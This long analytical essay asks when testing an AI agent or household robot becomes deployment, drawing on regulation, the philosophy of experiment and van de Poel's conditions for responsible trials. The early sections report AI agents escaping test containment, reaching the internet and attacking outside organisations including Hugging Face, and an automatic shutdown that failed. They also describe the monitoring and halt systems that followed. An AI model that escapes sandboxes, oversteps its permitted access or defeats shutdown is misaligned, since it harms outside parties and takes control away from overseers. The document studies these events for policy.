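Anthropic disclosed a similar failure that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

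### What OpenAI changed

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which had not covered the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

On 20 September another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume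 work after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It paused because its containment had failed again, even though the effect on outsiders was trivial, with somebody's chatbot receiving some unexpected questions.

In October OpenAI ended live internet access in frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences. A job now stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

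Working offline makes tests less realistic, and robot makers test outside the laboratory to avoid the same problem. In July OpenAI had argued that companies also need limited, monitored deployment because evaluations never perfectly match real use. If agents no longer use the live internet in training, some of their faults will first appear when employees or customers use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal deployment therefore resembles California's safety-driver stage, except that the company itself gives permission to proceed.

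### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has asked both companies about the summer's incidents, but by 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation. The companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October the office sent formal requests for information, covering, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

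Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers both cases because both happened during testing. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion is for deliberate trials, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test environment.

The Act's rules for the most powerful models give the Commission a better argument. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. That duty would mean little during development if research were always exempt. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

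The companies could reply that the duty applies only to general-purpose models, and that the Act's definition of these excludes research models not yet on the market. This argument would probably protect OpenAI for the research model behind most of the July activity. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset, and the argument would be weaker for that model if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market. The Act could then apply to one agent involved in the break-in but not to another.

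### Trials in the open

Some developers deliberately let agents deal with real people. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to customers who pressed for them, told customers it would deliver orders in person, and for a while directed payments to an account that did not exist.

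The design kept the effects of these mistakes inside the building. Claude's email tool could not send real email, and its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs staff, who played the wholesaler. A customer who overpaid for a drink at least knew that an AI was running the shop.

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025, has fewer barriers. Several companies' models, each with its own computer and access to the live internet, pursue goals that Sage sets while the public watches online. In an early round they raised about $2,000 for charity. Later, over two weeks, they sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and Sage's own review found that most contained errors or fabrications. Many went to addresses that the agents had made up, so fewer people received them.

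On Christmas Day 2025, an agent whose goal was to perform acts of kindness emailed Rob Pike, a co-designer of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike complained angrily in public. Sage, which ran the agent, then told its agents not to send unsolicited email. The message took at most a minute of Pike's time, so his complaint was about being part of somebody else's trial without agreeing to it.

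The shop and the AI Village both used models that were already on sale, so under a definition like SB 53's, deployment had happened before either trial began. But Anthropic and Sage were testing agents, which combined released models with new tools, instructions and permissions. Giving an old model an email account can change whom it affects more than releasing a new model does, and a law that defines only the deployment of models would not count that change as deployment.

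### Three possible thresholds

There are at least three places to draw the line between evaluating an agent and deploying it.

| Event | Outsiders have access | People rely on it for real work | It can affect people outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff use the long-running model | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's July hacking tests | No | No | Yes, though OpenAI meant to prevent it |
| Claude's shop | Yes, the model was on sale | Yes, on a small scale | Hardly |
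| The AI Village's emails | Yes, the models were on sale | Partly, as in the fundraising | Yes |
| The 200-home robot trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access by outsiders is close to California's definition, and it is the easiest of the three to apply, because a company knows when it first gives someone else a model and a regulator can check the date. It suits rules about what buyers should know. But it doesn't cover the July break-in, because the agents belonged to a model that the company had not given to anyone outside, and it wouldn't cover another break-in by agents of that kind.

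If an evaluation becomes a deployment once people rely on the system for real work, then OpenAI's staff were already using the long-running model as a deployed system. It was doing serious research by then, and had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The July tests would still be evaluations, because OpenAI wanted the agents' answers only to score them. It is harder to say when the change happens, because a researcher may come to depend on a model within days of first trying it, without anyone deciding that she should. Outsiders can also start relying on a model without the developer's agreement, as the speedrun contestants did.

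Defining deployment as the ability to affect people outside the test would cover the July tests, but "ability" needs a definition. If any conceivable route to the outside counts, almost every test of a powerful model is a deployment, because OpenAI's attackers also got out of reinforced environments. If only a deliberate connection counts, the July tests are evaluations.

A more workable version would treat evaluation as deployment once the developer has good reason to think that the agent could do something to outsiders that matters to them. Loading a public web page would not normally qualify, but placing an order or writing to a stranger could. Under this version, OpenAI's tests arguably became deployment in late May, when its staff saw the forbidden internet access, rather than in July, when Hugging Face was harmed. A company could avoid the rule by not looking closely at what its agent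 might do, so the rule would also have to count what a competent developer should have known.

OpenAI's policies already tie some safeguards to a model's capability instead of its release. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires protection during development for any model that reaches its highest risk level, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026 the company went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. Because both measures cover development, applying them doesn't require deciding when deployment begins.

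The same threshold fits robots. It is easier to apply to them in one respect, because a robot's reach has physical limits that anyone can measure, whereas an agent running in a Californian data centre can get into an Australian health portal. A robot behind a laboratory fence can hurt only the people inside. In the 200-home trial, the robot can scald a visiting child, so the trial counts as deployment from its first day, whoever operates the robot and whether or not the family pays.

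But a self-driving car crosses this threshold just as early, on its first trip down a public street with a trained safety driver. If every such trip were a deployment, a manufacturer in California would need a deployment permit before it could drive the test miles required to get one. The threshold is therefore better for deciding when to protect outsiders than for defining deployment. The car could legally remain a test vehicle while its manufacturer still had obligations to nearby pedestrians.

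## What would make a deployment an experiment?

Whether a trial is an experiment depends on what somebody is doing to find something out, not on the permits, payment, access or market entry that the laws on self-driving cars and AI models use to sort trials. A company could hold every permit it needs and learn nothing, or run a careful study on a product it has sold for years.

People use the word "experiment" in two main senses. In the narrow sense, an experiment is a planned intervention with observation and controls, made to answer a stated question. In the wide sense, it is any intervention with uncertain results that people could learn from. A drug trial is an experiment in both senses, while opening a café on a quiet street is usually one only in the wide sense.

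### The narrow sense

"Experiment" comes from a Latin verb meaning to try or to test, and for centuries scholars applied the word to many kinds of experience. Some of the philosopher David Hume's "experiments" were records of everyday life. In *Experiments*, Hansson (2015) dates the modern meaning to the first half of the nineteenth century, when the scientist John Herschel distinguished observation, which is noting facts as they occur, from experiment, which is setting causes in motion and deliberately varying them. For example, a biologist who wants to know how a grey heron feeds its young should watch without disturbing it. If she wants to know whether extra fish would make the chicks grow faster, she has to supply the fish.

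Hansson defines an experiment as a procedure that intervenes in the thing under study to obtain an outcome that is at least partly predictable. He means that the set-up must determine some part of the outcome, so that repeating the procedure would give a similar result. The experimenter need not know beforehand which part that is.

Hansson calls an experiment directly action-guiding if the people doing it want the outcome for its own sake and could use the same method outside the experiment to get it. Such an experiment doesn't need a laboratory or a scientist. For example, Mende farmers in Sierra Leone plant two kinds of seed in adjacent rows to see which yields more, a practice they call *hungoo*. Clinical trials of painkillers and endurance tests of light bulbs also qualify. Hansson contrasts these with epistemic experiments, such as those in particle physics, which people carry out to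 learn how the world works.

The 200-home trial could be action-guiding in this sense. The company wants the robot to do laundry without hurting anyone, and after release it would put the same robot into the same kinds of home. It doesn't need a theory of why the robot succeeds or fails. If a competent trial shows that the robot knocks over kettles, the company can't dismiss the result by pointing to the quality of its software.

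Calling something an experiment does not make it one in the narrow sense. In 1993 Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit on roads between towns from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and two years later the limit rose to 110. The director of the Road Safety Authority announced the change as an experiment, but it had no protocol, no principles for evaluating results and no set number of deaths at which it would end. Officials ignored the doctors who wanted an ethical review. Hansson reports that the higher speeds led to more deaths.

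### Who controls a field trial?

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a new technology can be an experiment in the sense that natural and social scientists use. In those sciences, the experimenter stands outside the system under study, sets its conditions and decides when to start and stop. In an electricity network or a transport system, however, the operators and users are part of the system and act for their own reasons, so nobody can control the whole system from outside. Operators may, for example, go on strike or depart from a protocol because they think following it would be wrong.

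A fleet of 200 robots is much easier to control than an electricity network, because the company knows where every robot is and can switch them all off. The families' behavior is harder to control. After the accident with the kettle, the parents may start pushing everything to the back of the counter, and the robot would then have fewer accidents without having become any safer.

Kroes also argues that when developers redesign a technology during a trial, it becomes unclear what they are learning about. This is a serious problem for robots because their makers can change them overnight. If the engineer corrects the arm's movement after the accident on the twelfth day, the families have a slightly different robot for the remaining eighteen days. The company could leave the old software in half the homes for comparison, but that would leave a known scalding hazard in 100 kitchens.

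### Three ways to experiment

*Varieties of experimentalism* (Ansell and Bartenberger, 2016) distinguishes controlled, Darwinian and generative experimentation. A controlled experiment isolates causes. The robot company could give a slower arm to 100 homes chosen at random and compare the number of spills there with the number in a similar group of homes with the usual arm. In a Darwinian experiment, people try many different approaches and expect many to fail, as might happen if twenty companies each put a different robot in ten homes. In generative experimentation, people repeatedly improve one design based on experience, which is closest to how robot companies usually work.

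In *Expanding the Toolkit of Experimentation* (2014), an earlier working paper, the same two researchers accept that randomised trials are valuable for isolating causes but oppose treating them as the gold standard for all experiments. Their broader view allows a trial in which the robot keeps changing. *Understanding how city networks are leveraging climate action*, which compares the three approaches, reports that people often judge a generative experiment by whether it meets stakeholders' expectations. That is a drawback of the broader view, because a robot company's stakeholders include investors waiting for a launch.

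### How society became the laboratory

The idea that people experiment outside laboratories is older than the debate about technology. The American philosopher John Dewey described new policies as a kind of experiment, and sociologists in Chicago studied their city as a social laboratory. One of them, Albion Small, wrote in 1921 that social scientists, unlike laboratory scientists, mostly had their experiments arranged for them.

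Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger brought the idea to engineering in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. They described engineering as a form of social experimentation, because engineers cannot reliably predict how a new product will affect the people who live with it, and they proposed informed consent as the main ethical safeguard. In 1994 the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote about "real-world experiments", concentrating on technologies whose risks nobody can predict. For example, the designers of a nuclear power station can fully test their safety calculations only once it is running, when errors would harm the people living nearby.

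In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) recounts and builds on this history. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little operating experience with it to readily judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was. The same technology can be experimental in one respect and familiar in another. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging whether waste will stay safely in storage for 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a household robot may be fairly familiar when it folds shirts but still experimental when it carries hot water around children.

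Van de Poel argues that introducing an experimental technology amounts to "a de facto social experiment", because it will probably have unexpected effects even if people make every reasonable effort to foresee them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) applies this to the iPhone. When Apple launched it in 2007, nobody could predict how near-universal smartphone ownership would affect privacy or attention, yet nobody asked for the years of trials a new cancer drug would have needed.

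### Field tests and first use

Van de Poel is writing about introducing a technology into society, which he expects to happen after field tests. The first of his sixteen conditions for responsible experiments is that developers have exhausted other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. The 200-home trial might therefore only be preparation for the social experiment, which would begin when the company released the robot.

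But the families already pay for the robot, rely on it and live with its mistakes, so the trial is both a test and a first use. Sunday's home trial of its robot Memo also combined the two. Van de Poel's account can accommodate such cases, because he favours introducing a technology gradually, starting in a limited part of society, and 200 homes could be that part.

The company cannot then count the same 30 days as both the field test that should come before introduction and the first stage of introduction. If the trial is the first stage, the company should already have learned what it could from mock kitchens, and perhaps from its own engineers' homes. If the trial is only a field test, a later release to two million homes would still be a social experiment, because a month in 200 homes cannot show how people will live with the robot after five years.

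### Explorative experiments in robotics

Roboticists often cannot say in advance what a trial will test, because they don't yet know which features of a home will cause trouble. Schiaffonati (2022) describes such trials in *Explorative Experiments*, and she has also applied this description to rescue robots with the roboticist Francesco Amigoni. She imagines a team of robots searching a building for victims after a gas leak. The engineers can choose slow robots that communicate over long distances or fast ones with a shorter range. They can't predict which will do better in that building, so they have to send robots in to find out.

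An explorative experiment tests whether a machine does what its designers built it to do, and finds out what it can and cannot do in its surroundings. The investigators have no well-developed theory to guide them and may be unable to state a clear hypothesis at the start. They also have only partial control, and they gain some of it after the robot has entered its environment. In Schiaffonati's example, a robot has to get past round obstacles, but its designers had not explicitly modelled any obstacles. After watching the robot fail, they know that the obstacles' shape matters and can vary it in the next test.

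The results can surprise even specialists. In one set of experiments on place recognition for autonomous vehicles, some neural networks trained to categorise scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects. Schiaffonati writes that the researchers could not have predicted this without running the experiments.

She regards explorative experiments as action-guiding in Hansson's sense, and gives the systematic testing of a robot that assists an elderly person at home as an example of an action-guiding experiment. But explorative experiments fit his definition imperfectly, because he requires a repeatable outcome, and a robot's first week in an unfamiliar home may not be repeatable. Using 200 homes helps, because a fault that appears in 40 of them is unlikely to be caused by something peculiar to one home.

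Schiaffonati acknowledges that a robot's designers often run the experiment themselves, and so lack the independence that natural scientists at least aim for. In the 200-home trial, the company would build the robot, decide what counted as a failure, and profit if there were few failures. Without a hypothesis fixed beforehand, it could choose its measure of success after seeing the results. An explorative experiment is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none remain.

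### Is every new activity an experiment?

An obvious objection to the wide sense is that it covers almost anything new. Huitema, Jordan and colleagues (2018) make this complaint in *Policy experimentation* about research on climate policy, where some writers call any departure from normal practice an experiment. They warn that the word may mean nothing if it applies to everything. A new phone and a new flavour of crisps would both qualify, so a family told that the robot is an experiment would learn nothing about how dangerous it is or how carefully the company is watching it.

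A different objection, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, is that Van de Poel's proposal replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether an experiment with it is. Van de Poel (2013) replied in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, Peterson (2017) then criticised three possible reasons for adopting the idea. Changing the question can still be useful, because a regulator may not know whether household robots are acceptable in general but have enough information to decide whether 200 of them may work for 30 days with a remote operator on call.

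Van de Poel's criterion of operating experience also keeps his version of the idea from covering everything. Builders know a great deal about ordinary bridges, so building another is not an experiment in his sense. He admits that the boundary is vague, and *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook, notes that even a new bridge may be experimental to some degree. But a regulator can measure experience by asking how many hours a robot has worked, in how many homes and with how many children present, whereas the word "new" doesn't specify anything to count.

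Van de Poel adds that people can make unplanned experimentation more deliberate by introducing a technology in steps, monitoring what happens, and changing course or stopping. Companies, users and governments learn by trial and error in this process, and because no single experimenter is in charge, they have to agree who is responsible for what. This is a good argument for planning, but it does not show that an unplanned launch was already an experiment.

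Other writers who use the word "experiment" broadly would still not apply it to a launch in which a company sells a robot and pays no attention to what happens. Kroes (2017), in *New Perspectives on Technology in Society*, accepts that an experiment may aim mainly at a practical result, but requires the people carrying it out to intend to learn from it and to inquire systematically. The sociologist Gross, in *Real world 'experiments' are a much needed link between scientists and society*, describes an experiment in society as a "cautiously observed venture into the unknown", which people arrange so that they can learn from surprises.

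Much of this disagreement goes away if we use "experimental" to describe the technology and "experiment" to describe what people do with it. Someone who buys an untested pill from a stranger is taking an experimental drug, but nobody is conducting an experiment. Likewise, a household robot can be experimental in van de Poel's sense even if its maker isn't studying anything.

### Three versions of the 200-home trial

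Suppose the company could run its trial in any of three ways.

In the version with a protocol, the company states beforehand that it is testing whether a slower arm causes fewer spills. It gives the slower arm to 100 randomly chosen homes and records every spill and near miss, including who was nearby. It will stop the trial if the robot burns anyone, and will not release the robot if spills exceed a limit set in advance.

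In the training-data version, the robots upload video and records of their movements, which the company will use to train its next model. The company has no other plan for the trial.

In the no-records version, the company deletes the robots' logs every night and will release the robot in the spring whatever happens.

| Feature | Protocol version | Training-data version | No-records version |
|---|---|---|---|
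| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention | Yes, with planned variation | Yes, without planned variation | Only in the sense that the robot changes the home |
| Planned observation | Yes, including people nearby | Data collection, but perhaps nobody looks | No |
| A stated question | Yes | Not about the trial itself | No |
| Readiness to act on the result | Yes, including stopping | Yes, to improve the robot | No |

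When the robots arrive, nobody in any of the three versions knows how they will behave around kettles and children. If that uncertainty alone made a deployment an experiment, the version in which nobody keeps records would be as much an experiment as a drug trial.

Intervention is harder to judge. A robot enters the kitchen in every version, but the definition in *Intervention and experiment* requires a deliberate disturbance made in order to observe and measure its effects, so the version without records does not qualify. Mollen suggests that the researcher's intentions can help separate experiments from observational studies. Using location data to measure how crowded a street is would be observation, while changing the words on a public billboard to see how the crowd responds would be an experiment. But a company can misdescribe its intentions, so an outsider would do better to look at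 what it varies and records.

The training-data version collects far more data than the protocol version, but that doesn't necessarily make it stronger on planned observation. A camera can film the neighbour's child beside the kettle without anyone at the company watching the clip. A company that never checks its recordings for accidents may know less about the robot's dangers than one with a one-page form for reporting near misses.

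In the training-data version, the 200 homes would supply data for an experiment that takes place elsewhere. The company might say it is asking whether more data will make the robot better, but to answer that, it would have to compare a model trained on the new data with one trained without them, which it could do months later in its own laboratory. An explorative trial also needs a question, but it can be a loose one, such as what the robot still cannot do in a stranger's kitchen.

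Readiness to act is also a matter of degree. In the training-data version, the company responds to mistakes such as a badly folded shirt by using them to train the next model, but it has no plan for a result suggesting that the robot should not be in homes at all. The no-records version resembles Israel's higher speed limits, but Israel counted its road deaths, so researchers could study the effects afterwards. Outsiders might learn something about the robot's effects only if a hospital noticed an unusual number of scalds.

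Only the protocol version is an experiment in the narrow sense. Kroes's concern about control still applies to it, but less strongly, because changes in the families' habits or the software should affect both groups of homes similarly. The training-data version is an experiment in the wide sense. It would also be an explorative experiment if engineers reviewed the failures systematically to learn what the robot can and cannot do. The no-records version counts as an experiment only because the wide sense includes cases in which people merely could learn. On Kroes's later account, it isn't an experiment at all.

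### Deployment and experiment at the same time

The protocol version is also a deployment in the ordinary sense, because the robot is doing its intended work in the homes of paying customers. Kroes's later account allows for such mixtures of practical aims and the pursuit of knowledge, in different proportions. A/B tests are an everyday example. Online companies show different versions of a service to different groups of users and compare the results. The comparison is a controlled experiment even if millions of people already use the service.

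The legal line between testing and deployment is different from this one. A robotaxi company with a Californian deployment permit would be running an experiment in the narrow sense if it compared two braking settings across its fleet while carrying paying passengers, if its permit allowed this. A company with a testing permit would not be running one if it drove test cars for months and studied only the mileage and incidents that it has to report to the DMV.

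Whether a deployment is an experiment in the narrow sense also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. In the no-records version, the child is as close to the boiling water as in the protocol version, and the company is less likely to find out. If the company's duties to the family applied only to experiments in the narrow sense, it could avoid them by deleting its logs.

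## What limits on risk follow if a field trial is treated as an experiment?

A robot company's duty to keep boiling water away from a child should not depend on whether it planned its trial as a study. Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments apply with or without such a plan, whenever people have too little experience with a technology to judge its risks. Ten of his sixteen conditions limit risk or deal with harm that has already happened. The other six mostly concern consent, approval and fairness.

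### Sixteen conditions from three research codes

Van de Poel started from four principles of medical ethics that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard: non-maleficence, beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice. He then read the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, and the part of the 2009 Common Rule that lists what an ethics committee must check. He labelled each article with the one or more principles that justified it, grouped similar articles, and rewrote most of the groups to suit new technology. He added a fifth label, responsibility, because a few articles specified who had to act.

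| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Somebody monitors data and risks while respecting privacy. 3. The experimenters can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. 4. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. They do not undermine resilience. |
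| Beneficence (doing good) | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects receive information. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. 12. Subjects can influence it. 13. Subjects can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit. 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

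Some of these conditions come from outside research ethics. Condition 5 draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's case for trying out social changes on a small scale. Condition 6 comes from Collingridge, and condition 7 from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent every foreseeable risk often leave people less able to cope with surprises.

Van de Poel also weakened some of the medical rules. The Nuremberg Code forbids nearly all experiments that the researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone. He asks only for reasonable containment, because nobody can rule out particular harms from a technology that isn't yet understood. He also dropped the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because developers of an experimental technology don't have the figures needed to weigh them. These changes make sense for unknown dangers, but the robot company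 has no good reason to prefer the weaker rule for harms as familiar as burns from boiling water.

He presents the conditions as moral obligations that stronger reasons can override, and as a framework for argument instead of a checklist. The conditions contain no numbers, so any figures for the 200-home trial are illustrative. A real company would have to work out its own from tests.

### What the company can learn before it enters a home

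Condition 1 rules out a trial among the public if developers could reasonably learn the same things elsewhere. The 200-home trial probably breaks this condition in the case of the kettle. An engineer could have put a kettle of cold water near the edge of a counter in a mock kitchen and had the robot clean around it a thousand times. But she could not have learned there how a family behaves in its third week with a robot.

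The company could apply the condition by listing the questions it wants the trial to answer and first settling those that don't need real families. It would then have to decide when to end laboratory testing, because engineers can always test another object, such as a different kind of kettle. One workable limit is to stop when the tests no longer reveal new kinds of serious fault. A company in a hurry might choose easy tests to reach that point sooner, so someone outside the development team should choose some of the tests.

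### How many homes at a time?

Suppose the robot knocks over something hot once in every 2,000 hours of work, although nobody knows this yet. A 30-day trial in 200 homes, with 24,000 robot-hours in total, would lead to about twelve spills on average, while a 30-day trial in 20 homes would lead to about one.

This makes the smaller trial look far safer, but the comparison assumes that nobody reacts to the first spill. If the company noticed it at once and stopped every robot, both trials would end after one spill, the 200-home trial in two or three days and the smaller one in about 25.

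The size of the trial matters more when the company is slow to react. If it takes a week to notice a spill and act on it, 200 robots will work another 5,600 hours and cause about three more spills, while 20 robots will work 560 hours and probably cause none. Gradual scaling therefore helps most with harms that take time to show up, such as an older customer slowly losing strength, and with faults that reach every robot at once.

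A bad software update is a fault of that kind. After the near miss on the twelfth day, an engineer might send a corrected arm movement to all 200 robots overnight. The correction would be untested in homes and could make the arm swing wide somewhere else. Under condition 5, the company would stop all the robots from working near counters, then try the correction in the mock kitchen and in five homes before sending it to the rest.

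| Stage | Homes | Robot-hours | What the robot may do | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 0 | As many as the tests need | Every task, with cold water and dummies | New tests stop revealing new kinds of serious fault |
| Staff homes | 5, for 10 days | 200 | Laundry and floors, with an engineer beside it | The stop button and the remote stop work every time |
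| First families | 20, for 30 days | 2,400 | Laundry and floors, but no kitchen work | No injuries, and an explanation for every near miss |
| Full trial | 200, for 30 days | 24,000 | Also kitchen work, with nothing hot within reach | A separate decision on release |

The 20-home stage could miss spills even if the robot did kitchen work. If the robot caused one spill every 2,000 hours on average, it would have roughly a 30% chance of causing none in 2,400 hours. A clean result at one stage is a reason to continue carefully, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe.

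### Limits on speed, force and rooms

Speed is probably the easiest danger to limit. If the robot takes a fifth of a second to react to a child's hand, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres before it begins to brake, while an arm at a quarter of that speed travels five centimetres. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so the slower arm also hits with a sixteenth of the energy. The company could require the slower speed whenever a person is within two metres, and at all times if the robot's sensors cannot detect whether anyone is that close.

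A force limit covers contact that the robot fails to avoid. Engineers derived the existing limits for industrial robots that work beside people from adult workers, but in a home, a toddler's head may be level with the robot's elbow. The company would need lower limits for homes with children. It would do better to enforce them with weak motors than with software, because an update can't accidentally increase the maximum force a motor can produce.

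Neither limit would have prevented the near miss, since a slow and gentle push can still tip a kettle off a counter. The trial therefore also needs exclusions. The robot would stay out of the kitchen while anyone was cooking, carry nothing hotter than bath water, and never lift anything over a person. But every exclusion limits what the company can learn. If the robot never works near a hot kettle during the trial, the company can't use the trial to justify letting it do so after release.

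Condition 7 concerns problems that occur despite other precautions. An adult in the house should be able to push the robot off someone even when there is no electricity or internet connection. If the company's servers fail and 200 robots stop at once, none of them should be blocking a bedroom door. A customer who has a human helper should keep the helper during the trial, so that the customer still has help if the robot is taken away.

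### Who watches, and who can stop the trial?

Condition 2 requires monitoring that respects privacy, but monitoring and privacy conflict in a home. To understand the near miss, the company needs to know that a child was within a metre of the counter, but not the child's name or what the child looks like. The robot could calculate on board how near people are and roughly how tall they are, and save video only for the half-minute around a fall, a collision or an operator takeover. Families could also report near misses on a one-page form, which would catch some events the sensors didn't recognise.

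Condition 3 has two parts because a company that is able to stop may not be willing to. Fixing the thresholds in advance helps with willingness. For example, the company would stop the robots in every home after any burn, or any other injury that needs a doctor. After a near miss with something hot, it would stop kitchen work everywhere until it had found the cause. Whoever applies these rules should not be someone who has promised investors a launch date.

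The company should also test whether the stop works, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when a research model escaped in September 2026. Stopping a robot may itself be dangerous. If it freezes while holding a heavy pan at shoulder height, somebody has to take the pan away.

The purpose of condition 9 is to make named people responsible for these rules. The 200-home trial has a single experimenter, the company, but it can still be unclear who within the company is responsible for what. The remote operator parked the robot that knocked over the kettle. Someone else had to decide whether the other 199 should keep working, and the company should have named that person before the first robot arrived.

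### Lock-in and expected benefit

To avoid lock-in, the company must make sure the families can return to their old routines after 30 days, so it shouldn't ask them to replace their washing machine or sign a two-year contract. It should also avoid locking itself in. If it orders parts for 50,000 robots before the trial ends, a bad result will cost it so much that it may look for a reason to continue.

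Condition 8, the expectation of social benefit, is the easiest to satisfy, because nearly every company can describe some benefit. Van de Poel argues that an experimental technology always carries a possibility of unknown harm, and that imposing this on people is permissible only if some good is likely to come of it. This is his reply to the objection that companies should be free to sell whatever they like if it harms nobody else. The condition would exclude more trials if the company had to name a benefit that the trial could disprove, such as saving each household five hours of housework a week after subtracting the time spent watching the robot and tidying up after it.

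### Classrooms and warehouses

Later authors have adapted the conditions to particular settings. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, turns them into four procedures for testing AI in schools: gradual testing, detection of risks and side effects, explanation of why the system should work, and democratic oversight. The procedures get stricter across six levels of automation. The paper recommends small controlled tests before field experiments at the lower levels and would require them from level 4, where the teacher begins to hand over supervision to the software. From that level, researchers would also have to ask users about problems, because the teacher may not notice them.

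This fits household robots well. A parent who stands beside the robot will notice when it nearly drops a pan, but one who leaves it alone for four hours may notice nothing, so the company should telephone every week instead of waiting for complaints. The demand for explanation is harder to meet. Dekker and colleagues argue that a system is unreliable if nobody can explain its effectiveness, but a robot maker may have good evidence that its robot rarely drops things without knowing how the neural network achieves this. The company could more realistically explain each serious failure before the robot resumes the task.

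In *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) apply the conditions to warehouse robots and other new technology at work. They count collisions, heavier workloads, lost skills, surveillance and less freedom on the job as harms. Citing press coverage of Amazon, they report that serious injury rates were 50% higher in its warehouses with robots than in those without between 2016 and 2019. The warehouses may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that robots caused the difference. But the paper describes a plausible cause that a limit on force would not address: the robots brought goods faster, so people had to lift faster and their muscles had less time to rest.

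The remote operator's workplace is also part of the 200-home trial. One operator can probably follow what each of four robots is doing, but if she watches forty, two may need her help at the same moment, possibly while one is holding a kettle. The company should therefore limit the number of robots per operator and count how often a robot has to wait for help.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car's software did almost moment by moment.

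The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, from about 350 feet away. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, with several changes in between. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks.

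With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the crash, and in that situation the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound an alert. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

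The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but an outside laboratory's track test also found that the standard car either avoided hitting a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

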